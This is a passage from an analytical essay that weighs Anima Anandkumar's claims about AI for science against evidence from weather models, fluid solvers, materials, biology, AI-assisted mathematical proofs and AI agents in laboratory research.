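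Climate change may produce more weather unlike the weather these models learned from. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) examined forecasts of land temperature for five northern winters from 2020 to 2025. Nine days ahead, FourCastNet's second version was on average 0.45°C too cold, while Pangu-Weather, a transformer, was 0.07°C too cold. For the hottest tenth of forecasts, the errors were 0.91°C and 0.34°C. Both models' temperatures looked like those of 15 to 20 years earlier, closer to the climate in their training data. ACE2 had a similar lag even though it takes account of carbon dioxide levels, so a stable simulation can still be inaccurate.

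Anandkumar also cites this study but doesn't give its result for FourCastNet. Her group did, however, use only data from 2012 to 2016 in the last stage of training FourCastNet 3, partly to allow for such drift.

### Speed and resolution

Outside weather, a more basic objection to her claims about speed is that many papers compare AI with weak baselines. Nick McGreivy, a physicist who tried to use AI to simulate plasmas during his PhD at Princeton, found that it did much worse than published papers had led him to expect. He and his adviser, Ammar Hakim, then reviewed research on using machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a conventional solver, 60 had used a weak baseline, McGreivy writes in *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*. Some had chosen a slow solver when faster ones existed, and others had compared a rough answer from AI with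 a much more precise one from a solver.

The second mistake can greatly exaggerate an AI model's speed advantage. A solver that uses a grid four times coarser in each of three dimensions has 64 times fewer points to calculate. It can usually take time steps four times longer as well, so the work falls by a factor of about 256. An AI model that is 256 times faster than the fine-grid solver, but only as accurate as the coarse one, is therefore about as fast as the coarse one.

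McGreivy reports that all the papers with large speed-ups used weak baselines, and that researchers rarely publish their failures. Stephan Hoyer, who leads a team at Google Research that reached similar conclusions, said those findings were why he moved from such equations to weather and climate. Johannes Brandstetter, who co-founded a company that sells AI simulations, replied that AI might do better on complex industrial problems.

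Anandkumar does not discuss the review in *Dædalus*, where she writes that neural operators have replaced solvers in many areas and run 10,000 to a million times faster. In November 2026, though, she said that speed was only part of the story and stressed accuracy, according to Hindustan Times' *Caltech's Anima Anandkumar says speed just part of AI's story in science* (2026). The review gives good reason to distrust her general speedup figure until each comparison uses the best solver at equal accuracy. The review matters less for weather, where the European Centre's forecasts are a strong baseline, and McGreivy himself counts weather among AI's real successes.

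Researchers also dispute Anandkumar's claim that neural operators can produce detail finer than their training data. Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, using Fourier neural operators on three standard equations. A model trained on a 16 by 16 grid produced false stripes on a 128 by 128 grid. Errors grew even when the finer grid added points but no new detail. For turbulent flow, the error varied by a factor of ten between grids.

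Sakarvadia and colleagues found that adding a penalty for violating the equation, as Anandkumar proposes, made the results worse, possibly because such penalties make training harder. Training mostly on coarse data, which is easier to produce, with a small amount of fine data worked better. Anandkumar recommends much the same mixture, together with physical laws, so the two sides disagree less about what to do in practice than about what a neural operator can do by itself.

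*Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?* (Subedi and Tewari, 2026) helps explain the conflicting results. It proves that accurate predictions on a finer grid can be impossible even for a very simple linear equation, because the coarse data do not contain the necessary information, but that they become possible when the outputs are smooth enough. A neural operator may therefore predict accurately on a finer grid for heat spreading gradually through a metal bar, but there is less reason to expect this for turbulence, where the fine detail matters most. The weather results do not test this ability, since FourCastNet's developers trained and tested it on the same grid.

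### Materials and biology

As a warning from materials science, Anandkumar cites Google DeepMind's 2023 announcement that AI had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. She says that experiments later showed many of the materials did not work as predicted. McGreivy describes a different objection from materials scientists, who analysed the list, found it "mostly junk" and suggested that it contained no new materials at all. Either way, it is a good example of AI adding candidates to search through without making the useful ones easier to find. But DeepMind's model was a graph neural network trained on quantum-mechanical calculations, not a chatbot, so the episode shows that training on physics does not guarantee useful discoveries either.

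In *Dædalus* she lists new working enzymes among the successes of AI trained on scientific data, and cites her work with Frances Arnold's group on tryptophan synthases, which make one of the building blocks of proteins. By contrast with her other results, the model behind these designs did not simulate any physics, but learned from genetic sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. The essay does not mention a cancer drug, though it cites a model she helped to develop that predicts how proteins and drug-like molecules fit together. Her claim about a drug in trials probably refers to Iambic Therapeutics, a company led by her co-author Thomas Miller, which has a cancer drug in early trials. Reaching that stage does not show that the drug works, or how much the model contributed to it. McGreivy notes that drugs discovered with AI have so far done better than usual in the first phase of trials,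 which mainly tests safety, but not in the second, which begins to test whether they work.

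## Language models that make discoveries, and whether science should come first

Anandkumar's rivals at the big AI companies dispute her starting point, that science already has enough ideas. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that much of the progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, and that people could often have made them years earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took roughly another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. So the existing literature probably contains other good ideas that people have missed, and many copies of a model that has read all of it might find them quickly. Amodei expected AI to do nearly everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and telling people or robots how to run them.

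James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, said in a Scientific American interview, *James Manyika* (Nuwer, 2026), that scientists can already condense hundreds of years of research into months or even days. He was referring to mathematics, computer science, and the life and physical sciences.

A general model also has a practical advantage, because when a company improves it, chemists and geologists both benefit without waiting for someone to build a model for their field. It does not need to contain a simulator, because it can write and run one. Du points out in *The Scientist and the Simulator* that Amodei himself listed "developing better simulations" among the ways AI could help to eradicate disease.

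Google DeepMind sells general models but also builds specialised ones for weather and proteins, so it doesn't belong clearly to either side. Peter Battaglia, who works on its weather models, expects data-driven models to complement reasoning from first principles throughout science, according to the Simons Foundation's *Leaders Explore How AI Is Transforming Scientific Discovery* (2026).

### Mathematics

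The best evidence for general models comes from mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, its speed becoming infinite in a finite time, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for the answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found that a smooth flow can break down in this way. The proof has passed a check in Lean. OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that a major goal of its work is to "empower scientists".

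OpenAI's proof relied on an outside force pushing the fluid, which the prize rules allow. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof that a flow can break down without one. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that many mathematicians regard the version without a force as the real problem. Also on 20 November, Alpöge announced a Lean proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was generated with an internal AI model, and other mathematicians then began to verify it.

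The November proof about fluids bears directly on a question Anandkumar had raised in *Dædalus*. She noted that neural networks had helped with the Navier–Stokes problem but that "the symbolic analysis has so far been done by humans", and she asked whether AI could do both. According to a blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Buckmaster and Alpöge made heavy use of AI to calculate an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact one exists close to it.

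The solution is "discretely self-similar", meaning that the flow keeps turning into a smaller, faster copy of itself. The equations allow this: take any solution, shrink it to half its size, double its speeds and let it run four times as fast, and the result is another solution. If the first copy takes one second to appear, the next takes a quarter of a second and the one after that a sixteenth. Infinitely many copies therefore appear within

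1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds

and the speed doubles each time, so it has no limit. (The actual shrinking factor need not be two.)

A computer can calculate such a flow only approximately, and an approximate solution proves nothing by itself. Buckmaster explained one way round this in a July talk (abstract posted by Mastodon user theHigherGeometer, 2026). The computer uses interval arithmetic, which carries guaranteed upper and lower bounds through a calculation instead of one rounded number. For example, 1.414² is less than 2 and 1.415² is more than 2, so the square root of 2 must lie between 1.414 and 1.415, even though its decimal expansion can't be written out in full.

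AI has now done much of the symbolic analysis, so Anandkumar's remark is out of date. But the proof also combined a numerical solution with reasoning, as she had hoped, although Tao does not say whether a neural network produced the numbers. People also contributed, and Tao writes that the strategy was among those experts had expected to work.

Anandkumar can accept all of this without giving up her main argument, because a finished proof is very easy to check. Suppose a language model gets each step of a proof right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. A 1,000-step proof will then be free of errors only about 37% of the time. But if a checker such as Lean examines every step, the model can discard each mistake and try again. The remaining risk is mostly that the formal statement does not match what its author intended.

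Her own group released an early tool for this, LeanDojo, in 2023. It passes a language model's proposed proof steps to Lean, returns what remains to be proved, and searches Lean's library for theorems that might help. Caltech describes it as the first open-source framework of its kind. A year later the group introduced LeanAgent, which keeps adding to its mathematical knowledge as it works. Anandkumar is also using Lean and language models on a problem in group theory with Sergei Gukov, the colleague who once set out to show that neural networks were irrelevant to his work. She writes that LeanDojo "ushered in this revolution in math AI", which is probably too strong. OpenAI had already trained a language model to write Lean proofs of olympiad problems in 2022, and although this year's proofs used Lean, that doesn't show that LeanDojo contributed to them.

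The results limit her claim about ideas, because in mathematics the scarce thing was the proof itself, and AI supplied it. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics, where AI can generate and score huge numbers of candidates because checking them costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The proofs also don't help with what Anandkumar, in her TED talk, called the hard part of science. For example, knowing that a fluid's speed can become infinite does not make it any quicker to calculate the air flow over a wing.

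The proofs are not easy to understand, even though checking them takes little effort. Tao calls the Riemann proof enormous and expects mathematicians will need some time to digest it. According to Hindustan Times' *scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* (2026), one November proof's author says he does not yet fully understand it.

### Laboratory science

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running on its language model, Claude, had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does. Its originality is also disputed. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same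 finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) that Anthropic said it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

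A wider objection is to calling Claude the discoverer at all. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports that AI companies now present their systems as discoverers rather than as instruments like a microscope. It also reports that some people think this misdescribes science, in which knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing collection of tools.

Whoever deserves the credit, the episode fits Anandkumar's bottleneck claim well, because searching the databases took less than a day but finding out what the enzymes do requires laboratory work. The episode gives less support to her remedy. No known equation predicts what an unfamiliar enzyme does inside a bacterium, so a neural operator could not easily have answered that question either.

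Robin, a system of language-model agents, got further. Anandkumar cites it in *Dædalus* as a success of "AI scientists". In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe using it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin drew on the literature to propose helping a layer of cells behind the retina clear away debris, and suggested existing drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cells, and Robin analysed the results. After another round, it identified ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma, as a candidate. Robin also proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, which pointed to a possible mechanism.

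Robin still needed experiments, but it may have needed fewer because it chose good candidates, as a simulator would. Estimating the reduction would require knowing how often drugs chosen by specialists, or at random, pass the same test. Repurposing is also an unusually favourable case because much of the safety testing is already complete. A result in cells is still far from a treatment, and Du notes that over 90% of drugs that work in mice fail in human trials.

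A result in materials science suggests that better ideas can help a lot. Stefano Martiniani of New York University told the Simons summit about an AI system that had learned from a large database of crystals and suggested new ones that might be superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance. His collaborators made 18 of the materials that they thought least likely to work, and half of them worked. This counts against the claim that more candidates only make the good ones harder to find, though the system learned from physical data, as Anandkumar recommends, and not from text. It also suggests that the researchers were not good at predicting which candidates would fail.

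Some people outside her group agree that testing is becoming the main constraint. Cory-Wright argues in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery* that AI can now generate hypotheses faster than traditional research can test them. Zitnik is more optimistic about AI scientists and notes that laboratories have confirmed several of their findings, but writes that the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal.

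### Language models that use simulators

Both sides could be right if language models use physics models as tools. Du calls language models "scientists" because they read, reason and plan experiments, and she calls models trained on data from a particular field "simulators". She argues that discovery needs both, as well as automated laboratories to supply data. Anandkumar's written position is compatible with this view.

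People still disagree about whether language models need new simulators or can use ordinary numerical solvers. Steven Cowley, the director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (the Simons Foundation spells his name Crowley), said that simulating one configuration of a fusion reactor might take three months on one of the world's fastest supercomputers. At that rate, an agent testing 100 configurations one after another would need 25 years. Anandkumar has a strong case here, because a more intelligent agent would still need a faster simulator. She also told Business Standard that her models give "directional feedback" on how to improve an idea, which many conventional solvers do not readily provide.

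Du accepts that a language model might build the fast simulator itself, but argues that the simulator would still need its own data and methods, and that people outside the main AI companies are now developing both. If Du is right, Anandkumar's methods will remain useful even if language models write the code. But her company might not do as well, because its customers could ask an agent to train a model for them.

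Tess Smidt, who develops AI for physics at MIT, argues in *Physics Is Different* (2026) that the subject's data, equipment and standards of evidence vary too much for one kind of tool to suit all of it. Her argument casts doubt on both a general "AI scientist" and Anandkumar's single foundation model for physics. Gravitational-wave detectors, for example, use AI models that researchers built almost from scratch for that purpose. In another project, researchers used AI and physics-based simulations to search for new detector layouts, and found dozens that should be more sensitive than the current plans for the next generation. Building even one would be hugely expensive, so the project is a strong example of simulation replacing experiments, but it did not require one model of all physics.

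In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Harry Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries in a closed space, such as a game with fixed rules, a mathematical problem or a set of clean data. But scientists at the frontier have to decide what counts as data, which he thinks requires taking part in a scientific community. His example is BACON, a program from the 1980s that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws but worked from data that already fitted them. His argument also applies to simulators, which are closed spaces. The catheter simulations could compare shapes for the inside of the tube, but could not reveal that bacteria also climb the outside, because nobody had included that. Collins also says AI can never make a genuine discovery, which is harder to defend now that agents can propose an experiment, read the results and revise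 their conclusions.

### Should science come first?

Anandkumar presents the use of data centres as a public choice, telling TIME that people in a living democracy will want them to work on science and not just surveillance. Kumar reports that Anandkumar's focus on the UN advisory board is how AI can benefit people across the world, particularly in the Global South. Weather forecasting may be one example. Latent Space notes that, thanks partly to her work, anyone can now make a good short-range forecast on a consumer graphics card, so a country no longer needs a supercomputer to make its own forecasts.

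Economists have a more general argument that would help her. Companies will invest too little in hurricane warnings and new basic knowledge because they cannot charge everyone who benefits. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford told Nuwer (2026), in *Fei-Fei Li*, that computing power, data and talent are rapidly concentrating in private companies. She thinks this is good for innovation but unsustainable for basic science. Du similarly calls the funding landscape for AI built around simulation and laboratories "arid", though that claim is harder to defend since Project Prometheus raised $12 billion. The economic argument supports public money for science, but it does not show that science should outrank medicine or education. It also applies less well to physics models that companies such as Anandkumar's can sell to chip makers.

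The case for putting science first also depends on AI speeding science up, and the evidence for that is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* that the number of papers has grown enormously without a matching growth in progress. They think progress is limited by how well scientists absorb and build on new ideas, so producing results faster may be like widening a road that leads to a toll booth. They also warn that accurate predictions can lead scientists to keep a bad theory, as when astronomers kept adding circles to the planets' orbits to preserve their Earth-centred model. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Anandkumar has identified only one of the bottlenecks, and faster testing could make another worse.

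*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics shrank by 4.6% with the adoption of AI, and scientists engaged less with one another's work. The gains to individuals may partly reflect the kind of scientist who takes up AI. The narrowing is more worrying, and a likely reason is that AI draws researchers to subjects with plenty of data. Anandkumar's plan to use physical laws where data are scarce might counteract this, but her best result is in weather, a field with one of the best public datasets in science.

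The computational scientist Peter Coveney, the science writer Roger Highfield and Edward Dougherty made a criticism similar to Anandkumar's in *Big data need big theory too* (2016). They argued that neural networks merely fit curves to existing data, need more data than their supporters expect and can fail outside the range of their training. They wanted theory to guide data collection and model design. Anandkumar agrees that theory is needed, but the three focused on biology and medicine, where she has fewer equations to build into her models.

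She does address the risk of trusting a model that is wrong. Her group's TorchLean lets researchers write a neural network in Lean and prove limits on its behaviour for every input in a given range, not only those they have tested. Latent Space suggests that this could matter for a network that helps to control a fusion reactor. A proof could show that the network stays within safe limits, but researchers would still need measurements to check that it describes the plasma correctly.

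The most practical objection to putting science first is that other uses paid for the tools. Video game players created the market for graphics processors, and demand for chatbots has since paid for much faster ones. Google researchers invented the transformer to translate languages, and FourCastNet's developers later adapted one. Anandkumar told Latent Space that she takes what works in deep learning and tries to "make them a bit more principled". If AI companies had served only science from the start, she might have had fewer tools to build on.

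The same demand now makes it harder for scientists to get computing power. Martiniani said that AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months and is still not enough. But a government can reserve time on public computers for weather, climate and fusion research while companies go on selling chatbots, so it does not have to choose between the two, even though the slogan "science first" implies that it must. Anandkumar asked for something close to this in TIME.
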